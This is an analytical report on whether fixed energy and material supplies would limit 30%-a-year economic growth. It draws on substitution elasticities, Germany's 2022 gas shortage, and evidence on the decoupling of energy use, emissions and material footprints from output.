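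Suppose an economy tried to keep growing by 30% a year with σ at 0.5 and no progress in using energy. In ten years output would have to grow nearly fourteenfold, which would take a 42-fold increase in everything else. One more year would require a 160-fold increase, and by the twelfth year no quantity of machines would be enough. Steady improvement delays this by less than one might expect:

| Annual improvement in the productivity of energy | Longest that output could grow 30% a year |
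|---|---|
| 0% | 11 years |
| 2% | 12 years |
| 4% | 13 years |
| 10% | 18 years |
| 20% | 37 years |
| 30% | no limit |

In the long run, output cannot grow faster than B × E. If the energy supply, E, is flat, the productivity of energy, B, must therefore rise by 30% a year to sustain 30% growth, which is equivalent to the 23% annual fall in energy intensity from the growth identity. Substituting machines for energy can delay that requirement for about a decade, but the number of machines needed rises steeply. Stern and Kander prove a general version of the result. If energy is fixed, the efficiency of its use does not improve, and the elasticity of substitution is below 1, output settles at a constant level even if technology keeps making labour more productive forever. Ever better AI workers would therefore not be enough for explosive growth unless some of them worked out how to get more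 from each joule or how to supply more joules.

Scarcity would push research toward saving energy, because such innovations are worth far more when energy takes 34% of income than when it takes 5%. Sweden's history loosely fits this idea. Stern and Kander find that energy-saving technology there advanced more slowly after 1900 than before, and energy's cost fell from about 90% of GDP to just above 10% over two centuries. But one country's history isn't enough to separate the effect of incentives from everything else that changed. Sweden's switch from firewood to coal, oil and electricity took 200 years to make the average unit of energy about two and a half times as valuable.

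### Estimates of how easily capital replaces energy

The ceilings in the first table range from about 2 to infinity, so the value of σ matters a great deal. Researchers usually estimate σ from how firms respond to changes in energy prices. *Capital-Energy Substitution and Shifts in Factor Demand* (Koetse, de Groot and Florax, 2006) combines 156 such estimates from 21 studies of industry in richer countries. It uses the Morishima elasticity, which is the percentage rise in capital per unit of energy when the price of energy rises by 1%. In the CES function above, this elasticity equals σ.

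The results depend on the type of data. Studies that followed the same industries over time gave an elasticity of about 0.26 in the simplest case. Studies that compared different places at a single date gave about 0.83, and those that combined the two approaches gave about 0.51. The usual interpretation is that changes over time reflect quick reactions with existing equipment, whereas differences between places reflect decades of adjustment to high or low energy prices. With a 5% starting share, output could reach at most about 3 times today's level at an elasticity of 0.26, 23 times at 0.51 and more than 3 million times at 0.83.

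Other choices in study design matter nearly as much. Elasticities were 0.38 higher on average in studies that allowed technology to favour one input over another. Most of the estimates date from the 1970s and 1980s, and all of them are based on price changes far smaller than those a tenfold expansion of output with a fixed energy supply would cause.

Koetse and colleagues also found no statistically clear effect of higher energy prices on how many machines firms buy over the short and medium run. Firms use less energy per machine, but higher costs also lead them to produce less, and the two effects on their demand for machines roughly cancel out. They buy more machines only in the long run. In the version published in 2008, Koetse and colleagues concluded that the technical potential for substitution is large, especially in North America over the long run. They also cite a study by Ilmakunnas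 and Törmä in which capital and energy were complements between 1960 and 1973 but substitutes between 1974 and 1981, after the first oil crisis.

Stern and Kander fitted a CES function to annual Swedish data from 1853 to 1998, using both the growth of output and the falling share of spending that went on energy, and found an elasticity of substitution of 0.64 to 0.69. The falling share is important evidence because a Cobb-Douglas function would keep it constant. In 1800 the value of Sweden's energy, including food for workers and fodder for animals, was equal to about 90% of its GDP. As energy grew faster than the economy's other inputs, it became cheap and its share fell sharply. If an economy grew explosively on a fixed energy supply, energy would instead become expensive and its share would rise.

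A 5% share and an elasticity of 0.64 to 0.69 put the ceiling at roughly 200 to 800 times current output, enough for more than 20 years of growth at 30% a year. But Stern and Kander suspect that their elasticity is too high, because it implies that technology made Swedish workers less productive during the late nineteenth century, which is hard to believe. This result disappears when they impose a lower elasticity. An elasticity of 0.5 would lower the ceiling to 20 times current output.

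Evidence is also mixed on how easily industries can substitute between one another's products. Baqaee and Farhi use US estimates to set the elasticity of substitution at almost zero between different purchased inputs, and at 0.5 between purchased inputs and labour. *The elastic origins of tail asymmetry* (Nakano and Nishimura, 2021) estimates elasticities for 100 Japanese industries and finds the economy as a whole more flexible than a Cobb-Douglas one. These estimates cover all inputs rather than energy in particular, but they show that not all rich economies have low substitutability.

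It is unclear whether short-run or long-run estimates should apply to explosive growth. The economy would double about every two and a half years, which leaves little time to redesign factories or move industries. But the short-run figure is low mainly because existing equipment is built to use a certain amount of energy. With growth that fast, most equipment would be new, and its designers could plan for expensive energy from the start. The long-run figure might therefore be closer for equipment, if people already know how to make energy-saving versions.

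### Germany without Russian gas

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it supplied about 55% of Germany's gas, and Germany lost that supply within months. In March 2022, before the cutoff, Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues predicted that losing Russian gas would reduce German output by 1% to 3% in the first year. Studies for trade unions and business groups predicted 6% to 12%. The head of the chemicals company BASF warned that a cutoff could destroy the German economy, and the chancellor, Olaf Scholz, called reliance on such mathematical models irresponsible.

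The forecast used a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) illustrate it in *The Power of Substitution* with an example in which gas makes up 1% of spending and its supply falls by 20%. If nothing could replace gas, output would fall by 20%, because a fifth of all factories and workers would have nothing to do. If the elasticity of substitution were 1, output would fall by 0.2%. At an elasticity of 0.05, it would fall by 2.7%. Even very poor substitutes prevent most of the damage, because the economy can afford to pay much more for an input that makes up only 1% of its spending.

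Russia reduced gas deliveries to Germany in June 2022 and shut its main pipeline there at the end of August. Between July 2022 and March 2023, according to Moll and colleagues, the lost deliveries came to 41% of Germany's normal gas consumption. Extra imports from other countries made up 33%, and gas use fell by 20%, which left some gas over for storage. Industry used 26% less and households 17% less. Germany's GDP grew by close to 2% in 2022 as a whole, but shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated.

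Gas's share of German spending rose from about 1% to about 4%. Moll and colleagues' formula for translating such a rise into lost income uses the same averaging as Baqaee and Farhi's calculation for oil. For a 30% cut in gas imports and a fourfold rise in the share, it gives an income loss of about 1%.

Production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass fell by up to 20%, but other industries hardly shrank. The gas shortage did not set off the feared chain reaction from less glass to fewer bottles to less medicine, partly because firms imported products that take a lot of gas to make. Some also changed fuels, including a glassmaker that switched its furnaces to oil. Moll and colleagues conclude that a country may be able to replace gas even when engineers are right that their own plant cannot.

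Moll and Schularick were judging their own forecast, but the economist Tarek Hassan, who reviewed the paper for the Brookings Institution, agreed that the forecast had proved correct. In *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, Hassan (2023) added that good policy was essential. The forecast assumed that gas users would face high prices, and governments often prevent this.

The German case is good evidence against the view that an economy must shrink in proportion to its energy supply, but much weaker evidence about explosive growth. Cutting gas by 20% changes the ratio of gas to everything else by as much as expanding everything else by 25%, so Germany's experience resembled the first year of explosive growth on a fixed supply of one fuel. By the same function, with an elasticity of 0.05, losing half the gas would have reduced output by 36%. If the shortage had grown over several years,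 people would have had longer to adapt, and the elasticity would probably have risen. But Germany could also import gas, fertiliser and aluminium, which the world as a whole cannot do.

### Whether energy contributes more than it costs

Some researchers reject the cost share as a measure of energy's contribution to output, even for small changes. Ayres and Warr, along with the physicist Reiner Kümmel, argue that energy contributes far more than its share of costs. Stern and Kander describe two forms of this argument among ecological economists. In the first, properly measured energy use accounts for most of what economists call productivity growth. In the second, technological progress is real, but it raises productivity by allowing people to use more energy.

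Hulten's theorem links energy's cost share to its contribution to output only if firms can adjust their inputs freely. A lorry that already runs fully loaded all day can't turn more diesel into more deliveries, however cheap the diesel is. If most of the economy is like that, we can infer little from the price of fuel about how much output would be lost without it. If energy's contribution is much larger than its cost share, a fixed energy supply would limit growth far more. For example, if energy's exponent in a Cobb-Douglas function were 0.5 instead of 0.05, a thousandfold increase in capital on a fixed energy supply would raise output only 32-fold.

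The standard reply is that if an extra dollar of energy added ten dollars of output, firms would profit by buying more energy. Over a few years they would also buy more lorries to use it in, until an extra dollar of energy added only about a dollar of output. Economists also question whether energy use drives income or income drives energy use, since richer people buy more energy. *Energy and Economic Growth* (Csereklyei, Rubio Varas and Stern, 2014) cites a review of statistical tests of this question. The review found few robust results, except that income drives energy use when the tests account for energy prices.

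Stern and Kander's work is compatible with much of the ecological economists' history but not with their conclusion about the present. With an elasticity below 1, energy severely limits growth when it is scarce but barely limits it when it is plentiful. In their account of Sweden, more and better energy was the main source of growth until the second half of the twentieth century, when technology that made workers more productive took over. *Economic Growth and the Transition from Traditional to Modern Energy in Sweden*, their later study, attributes more than a third of Swedish growth between 1850 and 1950 to energy and to technology for using it. Stern and Kander also recount the historian E. A. Wrigley's argument that Britain and the Netherlands both had the institutions for an industrial revolution, but Britain had coal while Dutch investment was held back by the limited energy available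 from the land.

This explanation has gaps. Csereklyei and colleagues had long-run data on energy's cost share for only Britain and Sweden. Stern and Kander cite another study, which found that changes in coal production had no significant effect on British labour productivity between 1700 and 1915, but they think its method could detect only short-run effects.

The German case does not settle the dispute either. Gas supplied about 27% of the country's primary energy, so using 20% less of it removed about 5.4% of the total, before counting the fuels that replaced it. A contribution of 0.5 would imply a loss of about 2.7% of output, and a contribution of 0.05 a loss of about 0.3%. Both losses fall within the uncertainty about how fast Germany would otherwise have grown.

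Researchers disagree mostly about when a flat energy supply would start to slow explosive growth. If Ayres, Warr and Kümmel are right, it would do so from the first year. If Stern and Kander are right, growth would look almost unconstrained at first, but energy would matter more with each doubling. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, 1% more energy would raise output by 0.34% once other inputs had grown tenfold, and by most of 1% once they had grown a hundredfold.

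## How closely has energy use followed economic output?

Energy use has nearly always risen as economies grew, though more slowly than output. When output grows 3% a year, exactly how much more slowly energy use grows has little effect on one year's energy demand, but at 30% the effect soon becomes very large.

### Ninety-nine countries over four decades

The broadest evidence comes from Csereklyei and colleagues, who compiled data on energy use and GDP for 99 countries from 1971 to 2010. They counted firewood and other traditional fuels, since leaving these out makes the poorest countries appear to use hardly any energy. They converted GDP at purchasing power parity (PPP), which allows for lower prices in poor countries. The sample includes only countries with data for the whole period, so it omits Russia, the rest of the former Soviet Union and Saudi Arabia.

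For 1971, 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, they fitted a line through all the countries:

ln(E/P) = c + ε × ln(Y/P)

E is energy use, Y is output and P is population. The slope ε is an elasticity, so a country with 1% more income per person uses ε% more energy per person. The five estimates of ε were 0.69, 0.73, 0.74, 0.71 and 0.72. If ε is 0.7, a country with twice the income of another uses about 1.6 times as much energy per person, and about 19% less per unit of output.

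The height of the line, c, hardly moved. It fell slightly between 1971 and 1980, by too little to be statistically significant, and did not fall further after that. If technology had steadily reduced the energy people use at a given income, the line would have sunk, and a country with an income of $10,000 per person would have used much less energy in 2010 than one with the same income in 1971. Csereklyei and colleagues conclude that energy use per unit of output fell simply because countries became richer.

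Growth rates fit this explanation. Energy intensity fell fastest in the countries whose incomes grew fastest. In countries without growth, it rose slightly on average.

World energy intensity, the energy used per unit of economic output, fell by 1.07% a year, but in the average country it fell by only 0.40%. Large economies account for the difference. Energy intensity fell in most rich countries, in China after 1979 and in India after 1991, but during the first half of the period it rose in about as many countries as it fell in.

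### What a comparison between countries can show

A cross-section is an estimate from one year's data on many countries. It compares Bangladesh with Belgium in 2010, but does not follow Bangladesh as it gets richer. Anyone who uses it as a forecast assumes that a country that reaches Belgium's income will use energy roughly as Belgium does.

The line's stability over forty years supports that assumption, since countries mostly moved along it as they grew. A cross-section also captures slow adjustments, such as the layout of cities, that year-to-year changes miss. But countries differ in climate and oil prices as well as income, and rich ones can import steel and fertiliser.

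The sample also contains nothing like explosive growth. Its fastest-growing country raised income per person by 5.7% a year. The richest country in 2010 had an income of about $76,000 per person in 2005 prices, against a world average of about $10,000. Ten years of 30% annual growth with a constant population would lift that average to about $140,000, nearly twice the income of any country in the data.

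Estimates that follow the same countries over time give lower elasticities. Michael Jakob and two other economists used this approach on 51 countries and found an elasticity of 0.63 in developing countries and one statistically indistinguishable from zero in rich ones, so rich countries appeared no longer to need more energy to grow. When Csereklyei and colleagues applied the same method to their 99 countries, this apparent decoupling disappeared, with elasticities of 0.40 outside the OECD and 0.48 inside it.

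For the world as a whole, energy use per person rose by 0.72% a year and income per person by 1.8%, a ratio of 0.4. In the average country, the ratio was about 0.8. The world ratio is lower because rich countries used most of the energy in 1971 and increased their use slowly afterwards.

Elasticities are not necessarily below 1 either. Among ten countries with data for 1870, the richer ones used more energy per unit of output, with an implied elasticity of energy use of about 1.7. This result depends heavily on Britain, the United States and Canada, which industrialised early and had plentiful energy, and with only ten countries it is barely statistically significant. Still, the first countries to industrialise used much more energy per unit of output than those that followed.

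### The pace since 2010

World energy intensity has fallen by about 30% since 2000, according to the IEA's *State of Energy Policy 2026* (2026), which works out at 1.4% a year. The IEA's *Energy Efficiency 2025* (2025) puts the decline at around 2% a year in the 2010s and 1.3% since 2019. The last column of the table shows the energy-output elasticity that each rate would imply if output had always grown at its 2025 rate of 3.1%.

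| Period | Annual fall in world energy intensity | Implied elasticity at 3.1% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1971–2010 | 1.07% | 0.64 |
| 2010–2019 | about 2% | 0.33 |
| 2019–2025 | 1.3% | 0.57 |
| 2024 | about 1% | 0.67 |
| 2025 | 1.8% | 0.40 |

These elasticities are for total output, which also grows with population. An extra person on an average income raises energy use and output in the same proportion, so the elasticity for income per person is lower than the table's figures.

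Industry accounts for much of the recent slowdown. It has contributed about two-thirds of the growth in final energy demand since 2019, and its energy intensity has fallen by less than 0.5% a year over that period, compared with almost 2% a year in the previous decade. In 2025, energy intensity fell by over 3% in China and over 4% in India, but by less than 1% in the United States and the European Union. This fits the earlier finding that fast-growing countries cut their energy intensity faster. The 2025 figures are probably a better guide to the trend than those for 2026, when an energy crisis disrupted demand (IEA, *Energy crisis disrupts global demand trends in 2026, underscoring benefits of efficiency*, 2026).

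### Why useful exergy follows output more closely

Wiedenhofer and colleagues published their review of 835 studies in two parts. The second, led by Helmut Haberl, reports the studies' findings. The reviewers searched two academic databases and asked experts for suggestions, which produced 11,609 references from 1972 to mid-2019. Removing duplicates left 8,455, and the reviewers read titles and abstracts, then full texts, to choose the 835.

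The review included only studies of what had already happened in whole countries or groups of countries. Studies of a single city or industry would miss energy use that moves elsewhere, such as when a factory relocates to the next town. For primary energy and CO2 emitted within a country's borders, the review relied mainly on earlier reviews because the literature is enormous.

Relative decoupling was frequent for materials, CO2 and other greenhouse gases, but long-term absolute decoupling was rare. The reviewers concluded that past rates of decoupling could not deliver large, rapid cuts in resource use or emissions. Most studies did not find even relative decoupling for useful exergy (the motion, heat and light that remain after conversion losses), because it showed no long-term fall per unit of GDP.

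Over the twentieth century, primary energy use fell relative to GDP while useful exergy largely kept up with GDP, because power stations, engines and furnaces converted energy more efficiently. Suppose a factory needs 100 units of motion and its steam engine turns 10% of the energy in coal into motion, so it burns coal containing 1,000 units of energy. An engine that is twice as efficient needs only 500. Primary energy per unit of output halves, but the factory uses as much motion as before.

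The evidence for individual countries is less consistent. Useful exergy per unit of GDP showed no trend in Portugal between 1856 and 2010 and no clear trend in 15 EU countries between 1960 and 2009. In Mexico it rose between 1971 and 2009. In a study of four industrialised countries, it rose until the 1970s and then began to fall. It tended to rise when industry's share of the economy was growing, which would happen in an economy building many factories and power plants.

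Ayres and Warr take the close link as evidence that useful exergy drives growth. In their account, better conversion makes motion and heat cheaper, so people use more of both, and output rises instead of energy use falling. In a model of the UK economy by Marco Sakai and others, such efficiency gains account for a quarter of growth between 1971 and 2013. But causation could also run from output to useful exergy, as it could for energy use in general. The literature on useful exergy is small, and Ayres or Warr led nearly half of the studies in the review's list. Statistical agencies do not publish figures for useful exergy, so researchers must estimate conversion losses. One study of the UK assumed that appliances and machines waste no electricity.

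Much of the past fall in primary energy intensity may have come from more efficient energy conversion. That efficiency has a physical limit, and researchers found that its gains have slowed since the 1970s.

### Rich countries with flat energy use

A few rich countries have grown without using more energy per person. Between 1971 and 2010, energy use per person fell by 0.24% a year in the United States, 0.35% in the United Kingdom and 0.16% in Denmark. In Sweden it has been roughly flat since the early 1970s. Total US energy use still rose over the period because the population grew.

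Csereklyei and colleagues explain most of this as convergence. In 1971 the UK used a lot of energy for its income, and by 2010 it used little. Across their sample, countries that started with high energy intensity cut it fastest, while intensity often rose in countries that started low. Countries with the same income differed much more in energy use in the nineteenth century than they do today. A country that starts with high energy intensity can therefore grow for decades without using more energy while it catches up with others, but the effect weakens as the gap closes. The United States still uses more energy than its income would predict, so it has more room to converge.

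US energy use has continued to flatten since then. *What Drives Energy Use?* (Benatia, Molinié and Pineau, 2026) found that energy use per person fell by 12.8% between 2006 and 2022. It split the change into the effects of activity (such as floor space and distance driven), weather, and energy used per unit of activity. Lower energy use per unit of activity would have cut the total by about 16% on its own, and commercial buildings contributed most to this. More commercial floor space offset part of the saving, and weather made almost no difference.

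A shrinking industrial sector explains little of the fall, since industrial output per person hardly changed. But Benatia and colleagues treat industry as a single sector. If US firms stopped smelting aluminium and made more medicines, or bought half-finished parts abroad instead of making them, the change would appear as lower energy use per unit of activity. Earlier studies disagree about how much shifts between industries mattered. Gilbert Metcalf attributed most of the decline between 1970 and 2003 to changes within sectors, whereas Ian Sue Wing found that shifts between industries mattered more over 1958–2000 as a whole, but improvements within industries mattered more after 1980.

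Imports matter more in Europe. Moreau and others, in a study included in Wiedenhofer and colleagues' review, found that changes in the mix of industries reduced EU energy use between 1990 and 2014 about as much as efficiency gains did. They concluded that outsourcing energy-intensive production largely explained the decoupling. Naqvi and Zwickl counted the energy used abroad to make EU imports and still found some relative decoupling in the typical EU country in almost every sector between 1995 and 2008. Imports seem to explain much of the fall in European energy use, but not all of the improvement in energy use per unit of output.

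The size of the outsourcing effect is hard to measure. A country's energy footprint can exceed its domestic use simply because its trading partners make the same goods less efficiently, so the reviewers warn against attributing the whole difference to outsourcing. World figures avoid this problem. They show energy intensity falling by 1.07% a year but no fall in energy use per person.

### How revisions to GDP change the record

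Energy intensity also depends on how statisticians measure GDP, and they change their methods regularly. The United States has made 15 major revisions since 1947, for example to change which activities count as production, recalculating past growth each time. The US economy grew fourfold between 1929 and 1986 according to the 1980 method, but sixfold according to the 2018 method.

Semieniuk (2023), in *Inconsistent definitions of GDP*, measured how such revisions affect decoupling. With the same energy data, US energy intensity from 1930 to the early 1980s falls 1.5 times as fast on recent GDP figures as on those available in 1984. Semieniuk also compared editions of the Penn World Table, a widely used collection of national GDP figures, over ten-year periods. Between 10% and 15% of countries switched between relative decoupling and resource use growing faster than output from one edition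 to another.

Absolute decoupling is even more sensitive to GDP revisions in some countries, because changing slightly negative growth to slightly positive growth can make a country appear to have decoupled. The largest differences between recent editions were mostly in African countries, where forecasters often hope growth will need less energy than it did elsewhere. Csereklyei and colleagues used GDP figures from a 2012 edition, so their results for particular countries might look different today, but a pattern across 99 countries should be more robust.

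Revisions to the world figures are much smaller. Semieniuk found that newer GDP data speed up the fall in world energy intensity by at most 0.2 percentage points a year. Revisions can also slow the measured fall. New data have lowered the rate for 1990 to 2010 from 1.3% to 1.2% a year, according to ESMAP's *Energy Efficiency*, a chapter of a report on progress towards the UN's energy goals. The United Nations aims to double that rate. Differences this small matter in disputes about whether the world is on track at 3% growth, but they are negligible next to the 23% annual fall in energy intensity that would keep energy use flat at 30% growth.

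Measurement could matter far more in an explosively growing economy, where so many products would be new. In *A response to Jonathan Aldred*, Parrique warns of this with the example of Ireland, where multinational companies book profits that inflate GDP. Ireland's emissions therefore seem to decouple much more from GDP than from a measure of income that excludes those profits. If AI companies' profits or the quality of their services were just as hard to measure, GDP might rise quickly but be a poor guide to how many joules each unit of real output needs.

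### Why CO2 has decoupled further than energy

Reports that growth has already decoupled are usually about CO2. Green's *92% of the global economy is decoupling emissions from growth* summarises a 2025 study by the Energy & Climate Intelligence Unit, a British think tank, of 113 countries that produce over 97% of world GDP. Between 2015 and 2023, emissions fell while output grew in 43 countries with over 46% of world GDP, up from 32 countries with just over 38% in the decade before the 2015 Paris agreement. Adding the 40 countries where emissions rose more slowly than output brings the 2015–2023 share to 92%.

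The study counts emissions from making imports, so these results do not depend on rich countries moving their factories abroad. That matters in cases such as Romania, where territorial greenhouse gas emissions fell by 75% between 1990 and 2023. The average Romanian's carbon footprint rose from 3.6 tonnes in 1999 to 4.1 tonnes in 2023, according to Parrique, a critic of economic growth as a policy goal. Parrique objects that the study ignores how far emissions remain from climate targets. The study also counts a fall of any size as absolute decoupling, and world emissions are still rising.

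For energy, the record is weaker. In 2025, for instance, world energy demand grew about three times as fast as energy-related CO2 emissions. The growth identity from the first section shows why the two can diverge if it includes one more term:

CO2 = output × (energy / output) × (CO2 / energy)

A country can cut its carbon emissions per unit of energy by burning gas instead of coal, or by replacing both with nuclear, wind and solar power, without using less energy. In principle, emissions per unit of energy can fall to almost zero, but energy use per unit of output cannot as long as people want heat, transport and physical goods.

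Changes of fuel can also push emissions up. World CO2 emissions grew by about 2.5% a year between 1960 and 2014, a percentage point slower than GDP. Between 2000 and 2014, however, both grew at about 2.8% a year, as China burned far more coal. Cleaner energy sources have usually added to older ones rather than replacing them. Csereklyei and colleagues observe that, apart from draught animals, worldwide use of a major energy source has probably never fallen, even when its share of the total shrank.

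Parrique sees falling carbon intensity as a one-off gain from changing energy sources, and he doubts that energy and materials can follow the same path. The argument is strongest for materials, since nobody can build a house without them.

### Ten years of growth at 30%

Ten years of 30% annual growth would multiply output by 13.8. The energy needed would vary widely depending on which past trend continued. The table assumes a constant population.

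| What continues | Annual growth in energy use | Energy use after ten years (now = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use grows as fast as output | 30% | 13.8 |
| World energy intensity falls 1.07% a year, as in 1971–2010 | 29% | 12.4 |
| Elasticity of 0.7, from comparing countries | 20% | 6.3 |
| Elasticity of 0.4, from world energy use and income per person over time | 11% | 2.9 |

The second and third rows use the same 99 countries, but in the second row intensity falls with time and in the third it falls with growth, by about 7.6% a year. Intensity did not improve in countries without growth, which favours the third row and its lower figure.

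In 2010 average energy use was 74 gigajoules per person (a gigajoule is roughly the energy in 30 litres of petrol). A 6.3-fold increase would raise that to about 470 gigajoules, which is less than the 728 used per person in the country with the highest use that year. A 12.4-fold increase would raise it to about 920, more than any country used per person.

Energy use could rise faster than an elasticity of 0.7 suggests if the growth came from a different source. Csereklyei and colleagues reason that the technical progress that lowers energy intensity must accompany the progress that drives growth. AI-driven growth may not require such progress. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, the economy can grow by 30% a year with unchanged technology by adding machines and AI workers, and ten identical factories use ten times as much energy as one. Energy statistics also include the electricity that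 AI workers run on, but not the food that human workers eat.

The early years of a boom would also involve a lot of construction, which takes steel, cement and heat. Japan, South Korea and China industrialised rapidly between 1960 and 1980, and a study by Kim, listed in the review by Wiedenhofer and colleagues, found that their energy use grew about as fast as their output, with elasticities of 1.01, 0.96 and 1.07. Kim counted only commercial fuels, which overstates the growth in energy use when people switch from gathered firewood to coal. Even so, these economies are among the closest historical examples of what an industrial explosion might look like.

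Other forces could keep energy use lower. Many appliances on sale today are only half as efficient as the best models, according to the IEA. Most equipment in an explosively growing economy would be new, so if buyers chose the most efficient models, average efficiency would improve much faster than it does when people replace a boiler every 20 years. Some of the saving would disappear if lower running costs led people to use more. AI research into better designs and a shift towards digital services could save more energy.

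Scarcity would push in the same direction by raising prices. Benatia and colleagues note that energy prices for users in France and Germany are about twice those in the United States and Canada, and people in the two European countries use about half as much energy. Climate, distances and industry explain some of the difference, but rich economies can clearly function on much less energy than North America uses. However, Europe has had decades to adapt to those prices.

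Even at an elasticity of 0.4, the energy supply would have to grow 11% a year for a decade; it grew 1.3% in 2025. All four projections assume that people can build mines, power stations and grids as fast as demand for them rises.

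## Has economic growth ever needed less material?

Since 1970 the world economy has grown about fivefold, and its annual use of materials has more than tripled. Material use per dollar of output therefore fell by about a third, or 0.75% a year. But some rich countries now use fewer tonnes of many materials than they once did, while producing far more. Faster growth might reduce their material use further if growth itself caused the decline, but it would not if the cause was a housing slump or the move of heavy industry abroad.

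### The American evidence

Dematerialisation means using less material to meet a given need. The boldest claims about it concern the United States. Andrew McAfee, an MIT researcher who wrote the book *More from Less*, looked at the total tonnage of metals that Americans use, not the amount per person or per dollar. He wrote in the magazine *Reason* that by 2015, steel use was more than 15% below its 2000 peak, aluminium use was 32% below its peak, and copper use 40% below. According to *Pessimism dematerialized*, a review of the book in *strategy+business*, use of nickel, gold, energy and several farming and construction inputs had also peaked. McAfee describes this as "broad and often deep absolute dematerialization".

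Jesse Ausubel of Rockefeller University began studying the same question with two colleagues in 1988. Iddo Wernick, who works in the same programme, has traced US use of 100 commodities, from iron ore to chickens, back to 1900. Human Progress' *America's Commodity Appetite*, an enthusiastic summary of that work, puts the turning point at around 1970. Some evidence also suggests that later industrialisers need less material. In 1978 Wilfred Malenbaum found that material use per unit of GDP rises and then falls as countries get richer, and that it peaked at a lower level in countries that developed later.

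McAfee and others explain the trend mainly by competition over cost. A drinks company that takes a gram of aluminium out of each can saves money, and a rival that keeps the thicker can must charge more or earn less. Firms can also switch to a lighter material or get more use out of equipment they already own. Sometimes a new product replaces several old ones, so someone who buys a smartphone may never buy a camera, a music player or an alarm clock. The Center for Sustainable Systems' *U.S. Material Use Factsheet* (2026) reports that the US economy has moved away from iron and steel towards lighter metals, plastics and composites.

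Cost competition pushes firms to use less material in each product, even if nobody cares about the environment. This should continue in an automated economy, where firms would still pay for steel, and AI engineers might find savings faster than people do. But cost competition only determines how much aluminium goes into each can, not how many cans people buy. Switching from steel to plastic also cuts steel use by raising plastic use, so a list of metals whose use has peaked can overstate the fall in total material use.

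### How imports change the result

McAfee's figures come from the US Geological Survey, which counts the metal that American factories and builders buy. They leave out most of the metal inside imported cars and machines. Material-flow accounts cover trade more fully, in two ways:

Domestic material consumption = domestic extraction + imports − exports

Material footprint = domestic extraction + raw materials used to make imports − raw materials used to make exports

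Suppose a country mines 100 tonnes of ore, refines it into one tonne of copper and exports the copper. Its domestic consumption is 99 tonnes, because the waste stays behind, and its footprint is zero. The country that buys the copper and uses it at home has a domestic consumption of one tonne and a footprint of 100.

Customs officers can weigh imports, but nobody can weigh the ore that went into them, so researchers estimate it from tables of what each industry in each country buys from every other industry. The calculation is

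M = q × (I − A)⁻¹ × y

Here y lists what a country's residents finally buy from each industry in the world, A lists what each industry buys from the others per dollar of its own output, and q lists the tonnes each industry extracts per dollar of output. I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The term (I − A)⁻¹ equals I + A + A² + A³ and so on, so it counts the car, the steel in the car, the coal used to make the steel, and every earlier step.

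*The material footprint of nations* (Wiedmann et al., 2015) estimated the footprints of 186 countries, counting the raw materials extracted anywhere in the world to meet each country's demand. Official measures suggested that some rich countries had cut their resource use while growing, but by footprint their decoupling was smaller or did not exist. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. Since 2012, upper-middle-income countries such as China have had higher domestic material consumption per person than high-income countries, but high-income countries still have the largest footprints per person.

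### World extraction since 1970

The two measures give the same result for the world as a whole. UNEP's International Resource Panel, which compiles the standard accounts, estimated world material extraction at 30.9 billion tonnes in 1970 and 95.1 billion in 2020, and projected 106.6 billion for 2024. Economic output grew a little more than fourfold between 1970 and 2020.

| Material | Extraction in 1970 (billion tonnes) | Extraction in 2020 (billion tonnes) | Increase |
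|---|---|---|---|
| Biomass | 12.6 | 24.8 | 2.0 times |
| Fossil fuels | 6.1 | 15.4 | 2.5 times |
| Metal ores | 2.7 | 9.6 | 3.6 times |
| Sand, gravel and other non-metallic minerals | 9.6 | 45.3 | 4.7 times |
| All materials | 30.9 | 95.1 | 3.1 times |

Economies use relatively less biomass as they industrialise, since people cannot eat fourteen times as much food, but their use of construction materials has grown at least as fast as output. Material extraction grew by 2.1% a year from 1970 to 2000, then by 3.5% a year from 2000 to 2012, when China and other middle-income countries were building cities and infrastructure. Material use per dollar of output rose during those twelve years. Growth in extraction then slowed to about 1% a year until 2020 and has since picked up.

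Recycling helps little while an economy is expanding. In 2019 recovered material supplied about 9% of what the world used, and the stock of buildings, machines and other long-lived goods grew by a net 31 billion tonnes. Even full use of existing recycling potential would raise the recovered share to only 30% to 40%. Fast growth would lower that limit. If goods last ten years and recyclers recover all the material in them, worn-out goods can supply about 74% of the material for new ones when production grows by 3% a year. At 30% growth they can supply only 7%, because so much less was made ten years earlier.

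### A test on 105 countries

World totals could still hide a group of countries that have learned to grow with less. Requena-i-Mora and Brockington (2026), in *Evaluating decoupling Evidence*, looked for them in the UN's footprint data for 105 countries from 1970 to 2022. For each country they fitted the curve

ln(M) = a + β₁ × ln(Y) + β₂ × (ln(Y) − average of ln(Y))²

where M is the material footprint per person and Y is GDP per person. A negative β₂ bends the curve downwards. They counted a country as apparently decoupled if the bend was statistically significant and the top of the curve lay at an income the country had actually reached.

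Twenty-five countries passed. The researchers then fitted two more flexible curves, which do not assume a shape, and required the fall after the peak to be clear, lasting and based on enough years. Eight countries passed with both curves: Bahrain, Benin, Cuba, Malta, Papua New Guinea, Portugal, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Seven more, including Germany, Japan and Spain, passed with only one, and ten failed with both.

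Few of the eight countries look like models for a booming economy. Requena-i-Mora and Brockington suggest that shortages of fuel and imports held down material use in Cuba, while higher export prices can raise incomes in Papua New Guinea without much new construction. They link the fall in material use after 2008 in Britain, Germany, Spain and other European countries to the financial crisis and the housing slump rather than to better technology.

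They argue that analysts inflate such findings by selecting countries, years and environmental limits that suit the conclusion. To test whether the choice of countries matters, they put all 105 into a single regression that tracks each country over time and removes changes common to every country in a given year. A 1% rise in income per person was associated with a rise of about 0.51% in the footprint. The curve of footprint against income bent slightly upwards, and separate regressions for each year from 1970 to 2023 showed no downturn either.

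To test whether the choice of years mattered, the study extended the British series back to 1875. No one calculated footprints then, so it estimated them from domestic consumption, the trade deficit, household spending, investment and the size of the service sector, using relationships fitted to data from after 1970. Between 1990 and 2021, Britain's footprint peaked at an income of about $31,500 per person. When the whole period since 1875 is included, the fitted peak moves to $126 million per person, which means there is effectively no peak.

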